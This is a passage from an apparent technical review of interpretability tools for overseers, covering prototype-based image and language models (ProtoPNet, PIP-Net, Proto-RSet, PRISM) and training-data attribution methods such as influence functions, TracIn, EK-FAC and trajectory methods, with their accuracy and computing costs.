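The second experiment shows a failure that can occur without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. Something similar could happen if a hospital collected its melanoma images from one clinic and its images of harmless moles from another. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice, but the network used them. It scored 80.2% on test photographs compressed in the same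 pattern, compared with 75.8% for the same design trained without compression. On the uncompressed test photographs, its accuracy fell to 44.8%.

The display showed one bird's head next to another with no sign of this, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the shape or plumage had matched. When Hoffmann and colleagues swapped a compressed photograph for the original, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes came out on top. Two photographs that look the same to a person could therefore get different explanations. An ordinary image network would probably have learned the same shortcut. The objection is that ProtoPNet's explanation, which should help people find shortcuts, hid this one. The explanation correctly showed which patches counted, since the prototypes did produce the totals, but it didn't show which property of the patches had matched.

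Compressing a random half of the training photographs mostly solved the problem, and accuracy was 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the originals. But only developers who already suspect that compression is a problem can use this remedy. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes in general. They worry most about medical images, where viewers are less able to notice that a match makes no sense than they are with birds.

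### Does a prototype stand for one thing?

A single good match doesn't show that a prototype has a stable meaning. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) proposed two measures of this, consistency and stability, which rely on photographs where people have marked the beak, wings and other parts. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) defines consistency as the percentage of prototypes that match the same body part in different photographs, and stability as the percentage that still match the same part after someone adds noise to the photograph.

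Neither measure could have exposed the compression shortcut, because both record where a prototype matches but not why. A prototype that matches the head in every photograph is perfectly consistent, even if most of its score comes from compression traces around the head. The measures also depend on labeled parts, which few datasets have. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted them to FunnyBirds, a second dataset with precise part labels.

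Schlinge and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, applying 22 measures to three designs on four datasets. The designs were ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, in which species share prototypes. On the bird dataset, the only one with marked parts, consistency was low for all three designs, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. A prototype often seemed to capture one clear concept in a single photograph but covered several concepts across the test set. This should worry an overseer reviewing one contested decision, because she sees only one photograph. Schlinge and colleagues trained every design under the same settings and got accuracies 5 to 10 points below the originally published ones on birds and cars, so well-tuned versions may do better.

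Their figures also show that displaying only the top two or three matches leaves out part of the calculation. On an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest similarity score, compared with 68 prototypes for PIP-Net. Most of these don't matter for any one species, since 99.3% of ProtoPNet's output weights were practically zero. That still leaves about 14 weights per species, roughly three of them negative. *Tell me why* suggests reporting what fraction of the prediction the displayed prototypes account for, which would take almost no extra work.

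Some prototypes match the background instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues reported that the software could find and remove these automatically, because the image patches closest to them come from several species. When Schlinge and colleagues removed prototypes this way, other background prototypes remained, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, apparently because the network had been using the background to help identify the birds.

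### Better prototypes, and deleting bad ones

PIP-Net is meant to ignore image changes that people ignore. Its first training stage creates two altered versions of the same image patch, for example with different colors, and trains the encoder to assign both to the same prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* explains that the prototypes compete at each location, so a stronger match with one means weaker matches with the others. In Schlinge and colleagues' tests, PIP-Net was the most accurate design and the least affected by changes in brightness, noise, blur and mild compression.

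However, the training protects only against changes the designers thought of, and PIP-Net's prototypes often fell on the background in two collections of animal photographs. PIP-Net also has no projection step. Its prototypes are output channels of the encoder, so the pictures shown beside them are patches that strongly activated a channel, and none is identical to the prototype. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to find channels that mix several concepts. The method links patches that activate the same prototype if their embeddings are similar enough, then looks for separate groups of linked patches, which can become separate prototypes.

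Other researchers have changed the encoder. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists ProtoViT, by Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, which uses adaptive prototypes with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Changing the encoder doesn't resolve the objection by itself, since the new embeddings could also pick up compression traces.

*Engram Memory Network* (October 2026) aims for prototypes that look like the input. On five datasets, its prototypes resembled the input on average 17% more closely than those of the best competing design, according to two automatic measures that approximate human judgments of similarity. Its developers acknowledge that human judgments, such as those the HIVE user study collected for earlier networks, would be ideal. A more serious problem is that choosing prototypes that look even more like the input would make the explanation more persuasive without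 making it more accurate. In the compression experiment, the display was misleading because the prototype and the input already looked alike.

A different response accepts that some prototypes will be bad and lets people delete them. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built Proto-RSet for this purpose. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform about equally well on a task. Proto-RSet keeps the encoder and prototypes of a finished ProtoPNet and considers only different output weights. Let w\* be the best weights, ℓ(w\*) their training loss (a measure of error), and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w\*. For nearby weights w,

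ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w\*) + ½(w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*).

The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit fill an ellipsoid around w\*. Deleting prototype j means requiring w_j = 0, and every point in the ellipsoid that meets this requirement is an acceptable model without that prototype. If there are no such points, the software reports that the prototype is indispensable. The smallest increase in loss from deleting prototype j is (w\*_j)²/(2(H⁻¹)_jj), which is small when other prototypes can take over. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, deleting prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415.

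The calculation takes seconds, and people without training in machine learning can use it. Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that the network learned to recognize the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants deleted 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including two minutes of computation. Accuracy on held-out photographs fell by half a percentage point. An earlier tool that retrains the network took 94 minutes of computation to make the same deletions.

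The squares were easy to see, unlike compression traces. The researchers' second case, a classifier for seven types of skin lesion, was more realistic. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and accuracy on test images rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It blocked the removal of the tenth, and when the researchers forced the deletion, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

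Donnelly and colleagues count the refusal to delete the prototype as an advantage because it prevented an unexpected loss of accuracy. An overseer could also take it as a warning that the classifier depended heavily on a prototype that appeared not to show the lesion. Proto-RSet uses the training photographs to determine whether performance is acceptable. If the network uses ink marks as a shortcut, deleting an ink prototype raises the training loss, and the software may refuse the deletion when it is most justified. Deleting a prototype also leaves the encoder unchanged, so another prototype can carry the same shortcut. Attackers can also edit prototypes, which *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies.

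### Prototypes in a language model

An image classifier makes one choice among a few hundred labels. A language model makes a new choice for every token, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If every prototype had its own weight for every token, as in ProtoPNet, 16,384 prototypes and 50,000 tokens would need over 800 million weights. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, found a cheaper arrangement. Their model, PRISM, dates from July 2026 and predicts each token as follows:

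1. A transformer, the usual kind of language-model network, turns the text so far into an embedding z.
2. The software computes the cosine similarity between z and each prototype. It sets negative values to zero and keeps only the k highest, which become the activations aᵢ.
3. It multiplies each active prototype pᵢ by its activation and adds the results. Whatever part of z this sum fails to reproduce is the residual, r = z − Σ aᵢpᵢ.
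4. The output matrix W, which converts an embedding into one score per token, is applied to each part separately: token scores = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ).

The mixture is sparse because only k prototypes contribute, and non-negative because no activation is below zero. Each prototype always raises the scores of the same tokens, given by the positive entries of Wpᵢ, and only the strength varies. It can also lower a token's score, since Wpᵢ may contain negative entries.

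In this formula, the active prototypes and the residual always add up to z, so the token scores equal Wz whatever the prototypes are. If someone replaced the trained prototypes with random ones, the residual would change to make up the difference and the model would write exactly the same text. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the scores depend only on the prototypes. PRISM's prototypes break down a prediction that the transformer and W have already determined. The breakdown is informative only if training keeps the residual small and the prototypes close to real text.

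The training objective has four parts. The first is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, and the second penalizes a large residual. The other two are clustering terms, one pulling each prototype toward the nearest token embedding in the current batch of text and the other pulling each token embedding toward its nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues tested the clustering terms on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a model with 124 million parameters and 1,024 prototypes. Adding them raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real embedding from 0.179 to 0.987, and the model's predictions were hardly worse.

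For example, without clustering, the prototype that contributed most for a story about a big, yummy cake favored "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the top prototype favored "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM does not project its prototypes onto single training examples. Ley and colleagues argue that each position in a text has only one observed next token, while the embedding there represents a range of possible continuations. They therefore treat a prototype as the center of a cluster. The passages shown beside it are neighbors of that center, so an overseer can't point to one of them as the example the model used.

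### A little help for Timmy

Their worked example comes from a story in which Timmy has learned that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little" something. The model considers "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" likely. Sixteen prototypes are active, and the display shows four:

| Prototype | Label | Tokens it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | idiom or phrase | bit |
| P76 | practical action | help, work, fix |
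| P884 | abstract repair | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | social support | help, love, patience |

This shows that "help" gets its support mainly from P76 and P497, while "bit" depends on a stock phrase. Training passages near P884 mention care, love, effort and creativity. These few prototypes are much more manageable than the thousands of neighbors per token in a nearest-neighbor language model. The other twelve prototypes and the residual share a single column, so it would also help to print the fraction of each token's score that comes from the four shown separately.

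With 16 active prototypes, leaving out the residual raises perplexity on TinyStories from about 3.5 to 6.6, while leaving out the prototypes raises it to about 11,000. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, though the residual could still determine which of two nearly tied words ranks higher.

The prototypes' names deserve more caution. For PRISM's larger models, Ley and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each prototype from its favored tokens and nearby passages. Prototype 8630 is labeled "psychological concepts" and favors "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". But both passages quoted for it end in "a sense of", so the prototype may respond mainly to that phrase. A person and the model can group the same passages for different reasons, which is the same doubt that ProtoPNet raised with pictures.

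A single prototype may determine little of a prediction, as another example shows. Prototype 2065 completes place names, and one of its passages reads "The Riverwalk in San". Its top tokens are, in order, "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", although the River Walk is in San Antonio. Because a prototype's token ranking is fixed, the higher score for "Antonio" has to come from other prototypes or from the residual. The published gallery probably makes the method look better than it is, since Ley and colleagues gave priority to prototypes whose top tokens and passages visibly agree.

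### Does it work at a useful size?

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM at sizes from about 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and compared it with ordinary models of the same design. PRISM's average score on seven standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. At the largest size, it scored 48.95% against the ordinary model's 48.89% when trained on one collection of text, and 47.32% against 49.67% when trained on another. On the second collection, it caught up only after training on five times as much text. The prototypes added 1.7% to the largest model's parameters and slowed training by about 3%.

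Adding prototypes to a finished model works less well than training with them from the start. When Ley and colleagues tried this on TinyStories, the prototype share (the fraction of the correct token's support that comes through prototypes) was at most 0.722, compared with 0.941 for a model trained with prototypes. The similarity between prototypes and real embeddings reached only 0.473, compared with 0.987 for the model trained with them. An overseer of an existing language model therefore can't expect its developer to add prototypes of the same quality later.

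PRISM also speeds up training data attribution. For every position in the training text, the software stores which prototypes were active and a few related numbers. It can then score all of the training text against a new output without rerunning the model on that text. Ley and colleagues found this 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method that estimates influence from gradients across the full model. Most of the gain comes from the stored records, because prototype-based scoring without them was only about twice as fast.

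It is less clear whether the fast scores identify the right training examples. Ley and colleagues tested them on the 124-million-parameter model with five text prompts, ranking training sequences by their total scores. The stored records recovered about 80% of the sequences that the slower prototype-based calculation ranked in its top 5%. The rankings also overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, and the overlap was greater when the calculation took the curvature of the loss into account.

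Both tests compare one estimate with another. Ley and colleagues say they don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth, and they leave further retraining studies to future work. They also compute their scores with the transformer held fixed, counting only how a training example would move the prototypes. An example that mainly shaped the transformer could therefore have a large effect on the output and still score low.

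### Correcting answers through prototypes

If prototypes divide up a prediction in a useful way, adjusting their contributions should correct mistakes. Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and, for each test, fitted a small controller that raises or lowers the contributions of active prototypes. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of controller to a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

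| Multiple-choice test | PRISM alone | Gain with prototypes | Gain with sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 6.39 | 1.70 |
| **Mean** | 40.58 | **2.72** | **0.32** |

More than half of the total gain comes from ARC Easy. Without that test, prototypes still lead, but by a smaller margin, with a mean gain of 1.50 points compared with −0.14 for the autoencoder. The mean also excludes tests with only two answer options, where neither method helped consistently. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on 10 million tokens, while the prototypes were part of a training run on 10 billion.

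The corrections are easy to inspect. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, PRISM first answered "white light". The controller then weakened a prototype for colors and brightness and strengthened two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to "heat". Afterwards, the software retrieved a passage explaining that the filament turns electrical power into heat. The passage supports the new answer but wasn't used to produce it.

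The same technique can suppress unwanted content. Ley and colleagues used keywords to identify 86 prototypes associated with sexual material and counteracted them while the model wrote. Another language model rated the texts for such material on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating fell from 0.668 to 0.154, with text quality unchanged. They describe this as removing the impact of parts of the training data. But the setting they chose does more than cancel a prototype's contribution, because a prototype that would have added one point to a token's score now subtracts four. The result therefore shows that prototypes are effective controls, but not how the model would write if it had never trained on that material.

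All of these tools work at the model's last step. In the bulb example, an overseer can see that the color prototype was too strong but not why the question activated it, because the cause is in the 48 transformer layers before it. Training with prototypes leaves some order in the later layers. In the TinyStories model, similarity between embeddings two layers before the output predicts fairly well which prototypes two tokens will share. But the computation that makes those embeddings similar is as opaque as in any other transformer. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes in the earlier layers too, so that people could trace which of them activated the ones at the output.

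## How can one estimate which training examples shaped an output?

In most AI systems, training examples affect an output only through the model's parameters, not through a vote among stored examples or a comparison with prototypes. So to learn what one example contributed, an overseer has to find out what the model would have done without it.

The direct way to test whether a training example shaped an output is to retrain the model without it and check whether the output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. For a language model trained on a billion documents, testing every document would take a billion training runs. The results can also mislead. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both look unimportant.

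The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles such cases by averaging an example's effect over all possible subsets of the other examples. But *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, points out that computing it exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, or more than a billion runs for only 30 examples. Practical methods therefore estimate leave-one-out effects and assume that removing a group has roughly the sum of its members' individual effects, an assumption that fails for the two documents.

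### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a statistical shortcut from the 1970s to deep learning. The method calculates how the model would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing it.

The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Suppose we give one example z extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and let Δ be the resulting change in the parameters.

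1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. For a small change, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Because θ̂ was already a minimum, ∇R(θ̂) = 0 and only HΔ remains.
3. To the same accuracy, HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
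4. Removing z takes away its share of the average, so ε = −1/n and Δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The loss on a query q, the output to be explained, changes by about the query's gradient times Δ:

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that the loss on the query would rise without z, so z helped. The training gradient, on the right, gives the direction in which the parameters would move if z were removed. The inverse Hessian determines how far they would move, which is further if the move barely raises the loss on the other examples. The query gradient determines whether that movement affects this output.

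The formula does not require z to resemble q. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly labeled a photograph as a fish. The first compared images pixel by pixel, and training images whose pixels were very different from the photograph's had almost no influence. The second was a deep network, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs, even though the network represented them very differently from the fish. Such images can help the network learn what is not a fish. A display of nearest neighbors would have left out those dogs, and an overseer who saw the dogs without an explanation might conclude that the software was broken.

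### A calculation small enough to check

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss ½(θ − x)² and four training examples, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best fit is their mean, 4. Each example's gradient is θ − x and its second derivative is 1, so H = 1. The gradient for the example 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5, but refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

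For a query at 5, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 5 = −1, so the predicted rise in loss is (−1)(−1.5) = 1.5. The actual rise is 4, from ½(4 − 5)² = 0.5 to ½(2 − 5)² = 4.5. The same calculation can be done for the other three examples.

| Example removed | Estimated new fit | True new fit | Estimated change in loss at 5 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
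| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

The estimates have the right sign and are in the right order, but the one for the most important example is much too small in magnitude because the formula makes two linear approximations. The first keeps the fit moving at its initial rate as the 10 loses weight, but the fit moves faster as the 10's contribution to the curvature disappears. The second keeps the slope of the query's loss constant, but the loss gets steeper as the fit moves away from 5. The first approximation accounts for 1.375 of the missing 2.5, and the second for 1.125.

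With more data, the error from removing one example almost vanishes. If each of the four values occurred 1,000 times, removing a single 10 would raise the loss by 0.0015015, and the formula gives 0.0015. If all 1,000 tens are removed, the original error returns in full. The linear approximation is therefore a minor problem for one example among many, but a serious one when asking how all the photographs from one clinic affected a diagnosis. Koh and Liang left questions about whole groups open.

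### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation relied on three properties of the small example. Training had reached the minimum, the loss curved upward in every direction around that single minimum, and refitting the same data always gave the same answer. Neural networks usually have none of these properties. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. A network with more parameters than examples has many equally good solutions, and the loss has zero curvature in the directions between them, so H has no inverse. Training also starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

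Koh and Liang dealt with the missing inverse by damping, or adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes its result. In the small example, λ = 1 would halve the estimated shift from −1.5 to −0.75. No value of λ is obviously right, and the survey by Deng and colleagues cites evidence that accuracy depends heavily on the choice.

Early results were encouraging. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss on an image network that had not finished training. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very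 deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy also depended on the test image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found out what the estimates were measuring instead. They removed training examples one at a time from five networks that recognize handwritten digits, and compared the estimated changes in loss with the results of three procedures:

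| Procedure | Correlation with the influence estimates |
|---|---|
| Retraining from the original starting point | −0.55 to 0.45 |
| Continuing from the trained parameters | −0.28 to 0.51 |
| Proximal Bregman response function | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The third procedure also starts from the trained parameters θₛ, but it searches for parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

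The first term penalizes changes in the network's predictions f on the training data, as measured by D. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. So in a neural network, the influence formula estimates how the output would change if someone made the finished model slightly worse at z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

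Whether this is good enough depends on the overseer's purpose. Bae and colleagues show that the formula still helps find mislabeled examples. They also point out that retraining a half-trained network mixes the effect of removing z with the unwanted effect of training for longer. But a photographer who asks whether a model would behave differently if it had never been trained on her pictures is asking about retraining. The formula can't be used to answer that question, because it holds fixed whatever else the model learned with the help of those pictures.

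Researchers now largely accept this reinterpretation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted it for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice. One remaining objection, mentioned in Deng and colleagues' survey, is that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as unimportant. Such examples have almost no gradient left at the end of training, so a text could score low because the model has memorized it.

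Randomness in training makes it unclear what an example's true effect is. Suppose a melanoma classifier gives a lesion a probability of 70% after one training run and 76% after another on the same photographs. If removing one photograph lowers the probability by one point, comparing two runs won't reveal it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how the distribution of outputs over many runs depends on the data. They found that some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. They also derive influence functions without assuming a single bowl-shaped minimum, which gives the formula a theoretical basis as a statement about many possible models. However, an overseer usually has to judge a single deployed model.

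### Examples that help first and harm later

A score computed from the finished model also doesn't show when an example mattered. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. At first the network learned to separate animals from plants, and the example of a dog helped it learn the sparrow. Later it learned to separate mammals from birds, and the same dog made the sparrow harder to learn. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and measured the losses throughout training. When they removed examples only for short periods, the loss changed most if the period coincided with the peak of the estimated influence.

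Similar reversals appeared in the Pythia language models, whose developers published many intermediate versions. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Adding up an example's influence over all of training only partly solves the problem. If the dog example helps about as much as it harms, its total is close to zero. That total may fairly describe the example's net effect, but an overseer looking for the origin of a behavior would wrongly rule the example out.

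### Cheaper estimates and what they leave out

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by using repeated multiplications to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. They do this once per query, then compare the result with each training gradient. This still requires a gradient for every training example, and an uncompressed gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. Current methods reduce the computation or storage needed for the Hessian, the gradients or both.

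**Gradient similarity** ignores the curvature and compares only the two gradients. TracIn does this at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results, so it can detect examples that mattered early. Without the curvature, a direction that thousands of other examples also constrain counts as much as one that only z constrains. Some versions use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. In the one-parameter model, this would give the 10 a score of 1 and each of the other three examples −1, which shows which examples helped and which harmed, but not by how much.

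**TRAK** compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. These lists have approximately the same dot products as the full gradients and are short enough to store and reuse. The compression adds random error to every score.

**EK-FAC**, the method Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the curvature but assumes it has a simple structure. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this matrix with two matrices of about 17 million entries each, one summarizing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, plus a correction to the strength of the curvature in each direction. It also leaves out the curvature that links different layers. Even with these simplifications, Quirke and colleagues note that such approximations can need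 many times as much memory as the model.

**TrackStar** combines several of these ways to reduce computation so that it can handle very large training sets. It rescales the gradients, applies an approximate curvature correction and compresses the results. It then finds the most influential examples with a nearest-neighbor search that uses gradients instead of embeddings. The earlier doubts about such searches apply here too, because the rescaling affects which gradients count as close, and a fast approximate search can miss some of the closest.

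**Trajectory methods** follow the actual training run, so they need neither a finished model nor a single minimum. Suppose that training used z at step t and ended at step T, with step size η. For the simplest kind of training, removing z from that step changes the query's loss by about

η ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t).

Leaving training example z out of step t shifts the parameters, and each later step shrinks or enlarges that shift. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each later step removes a tenth of the shift, so less than 1% is left after 50 steps. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to z's weight in training by working backward through every step. SOURCE approximates this derivative by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

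These methods are less general because their scores describe a single run. The scores can also be inaccurate if a method assumes the wrong training procedure. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that several of the methods assume the simple procedure above, whereas developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its scores with the effect of replaying the same run without the example. For GPT-2, the rank correlation at the smallest step size rose from 0.480 to 0.842. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.330 to 0.665 at the smallest step size, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the largest. The remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation and accumulates over long runs.

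**Learned encoders** need no gradients after an initial setup phase. For *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) computed gradient similarities for a sample of examples and trained a small network to predict them from the text alone. The network then scored examples 35 times as fast as a gradient method applied to the target model. In one search for toxic examples among 10,000 texts, it took 126 seconds after 247 seconds of setup, while an established gradient method took 4,801 seconds. But the network's performance dropped significantly on data unlike the data it had learned from.

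Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another fully applies to these encoders. If an encoder ranks an example highly, the overseer can't tell from the score whether the example influenced the model or merely looks like examples that did.

### What it costs in 2026

In *dattri-LLM*, which introduces another attribution library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on one B200, a current data-center processor with 183 GB of memory. They briefly trained three language models on 512 passages of 128 tokens each, then timed each method as it scored the passages for 64 queries. The table gives this time and the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of replaying the training without a passage.

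| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 minutes | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 minutes | 0.28, 7.8 hours | out of disk space |
| AdamW version, on random parts of the gradients | 0.76, 28 seconds | 0.64, 103 seconds | 0.63, 170 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.66, 17 seconds | 0.43, 7.5 minutes | 0.40, 57 minutes |
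| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 seconds | 0.33, 4.8 minutes | 0.37, 6.1 minutes |

The AdamW version offers the best compromise here, but caution is warranted because some of its inventors also developed the library, and the training runs had only 16 small steps. Trajectory methods make their smallest errors under those conditions. In a different test on GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues got 0.98 for MAGIC but only 0.26 for EK-FAC.

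Software that compresses the gradients can handle larger models. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 processors, at a rate of 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second. With uncompressed gradients, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters using eight older A100 processors, although plain gradient similarity worked up to 72 billion.

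These speeds are still low for a full training set. At 5.6 passages per second, scoring a trillion tokens would take four processors about 11 years. A company with 4,000 processors could finish in four days, and a single pass could cover several queries.

Storing the gradients avoids recomputing them for each query but takes a lot of space. For the 110-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed gradient takes up about 220 GB at two bytes per number. Liu and colleagues' compressed format stores 64 × 64 numbers for each of 560 layers, or about 4.6 MB per gradient, so a trillion tokens split into 512-token passages would need roughly 9,000 terabytes. A learned encoder that stores 512 numbers per passage would need about 2 terabytes. PRISM's records of active prototypes serve a similar purpose, but only for models trained with prototypes.

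Trajectory methods also need the history of the training run. In the version of MAGIC in Quirke and colleagues' library, the number of stored checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of training steps. A run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100 checkpoints, and for a 7-billion-parameter model each takes up about 84 GB, including the optimizer's running averages. The original version stores far fewer but must repeat more of the training. Quirke and colleagues made MAGIC feasible for a model of this size by training only small added matrices, called adapters, on 130 million tokens.

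An outside auditor often has no checkpoints from training. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only the final parameters, MAGIC and SOURCE can cover only the auditor's own further training. Methods that work from the final parameters avoid this limit, but they still need the training data.

An auditor with a small budget could use a keyword or embedding search to pick a few thousand candidates, then compute influence only for those. But the shortlist would contain only examples that resemble the query, so it would miss the dog images that helped the network recognize a fish.

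## Are the examples that influence methods return the ones that mattered?

An overseer who asks which training examples shaped an output sees only the top of a ranking that may cover millions of examples. A method can rank the whole training set fairly well and still put the wrong ten first, so the top of the list needs to be tested separately.

Suppose a language model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and an influence method returns ten sentences from the training text. Researchers can check such a list in three ways:

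1. Delete the highest-ranked examples, train again, and compare the damage with that from deleting equally many examples at random.
2. Teach a model an invented fact through documents written for the purpose, and count how many of those documents the method returns.
3. Take every sentence that links Warsaw with Poland out of the corpus, train a second model on the rest, and confirm that it no longer knows the answer. Then see whether the method, applied to the original model, ranks the removed sentences highly.

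Deleting the ranked examples and retraining is the only test that measures their effect directly. The other tests check whether the list contains examples that would be expected to have had an effect, so a method can score worse for returning an example that mattered for a less obvious reason.

### Taking a property out of the corpus

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published the most careful test of the third kind, *Under the Influence*, in November 2026. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The properties they removed were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. Each grammar query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A query counted only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the model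 trained without the pattern did not.

For grammar, the removal mostly worked. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Sindlinger and colleagues then scored a sample of five million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a slightly simpler relative of EK-FAC). The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the removed property, using the best method for each row.

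| Property | Example | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity word | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, general text | Warsaw, capital of Poland | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | at most 26% |

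Even the low figures are far above chance. If 50 of the five million sentences state a fact, a random list of ten would include one of them about once in 10,000 tries.

However, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two versions share. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct version alone was not enough. An overseer investigating a real output would rarely have both versions, and may not know whether the output is right.

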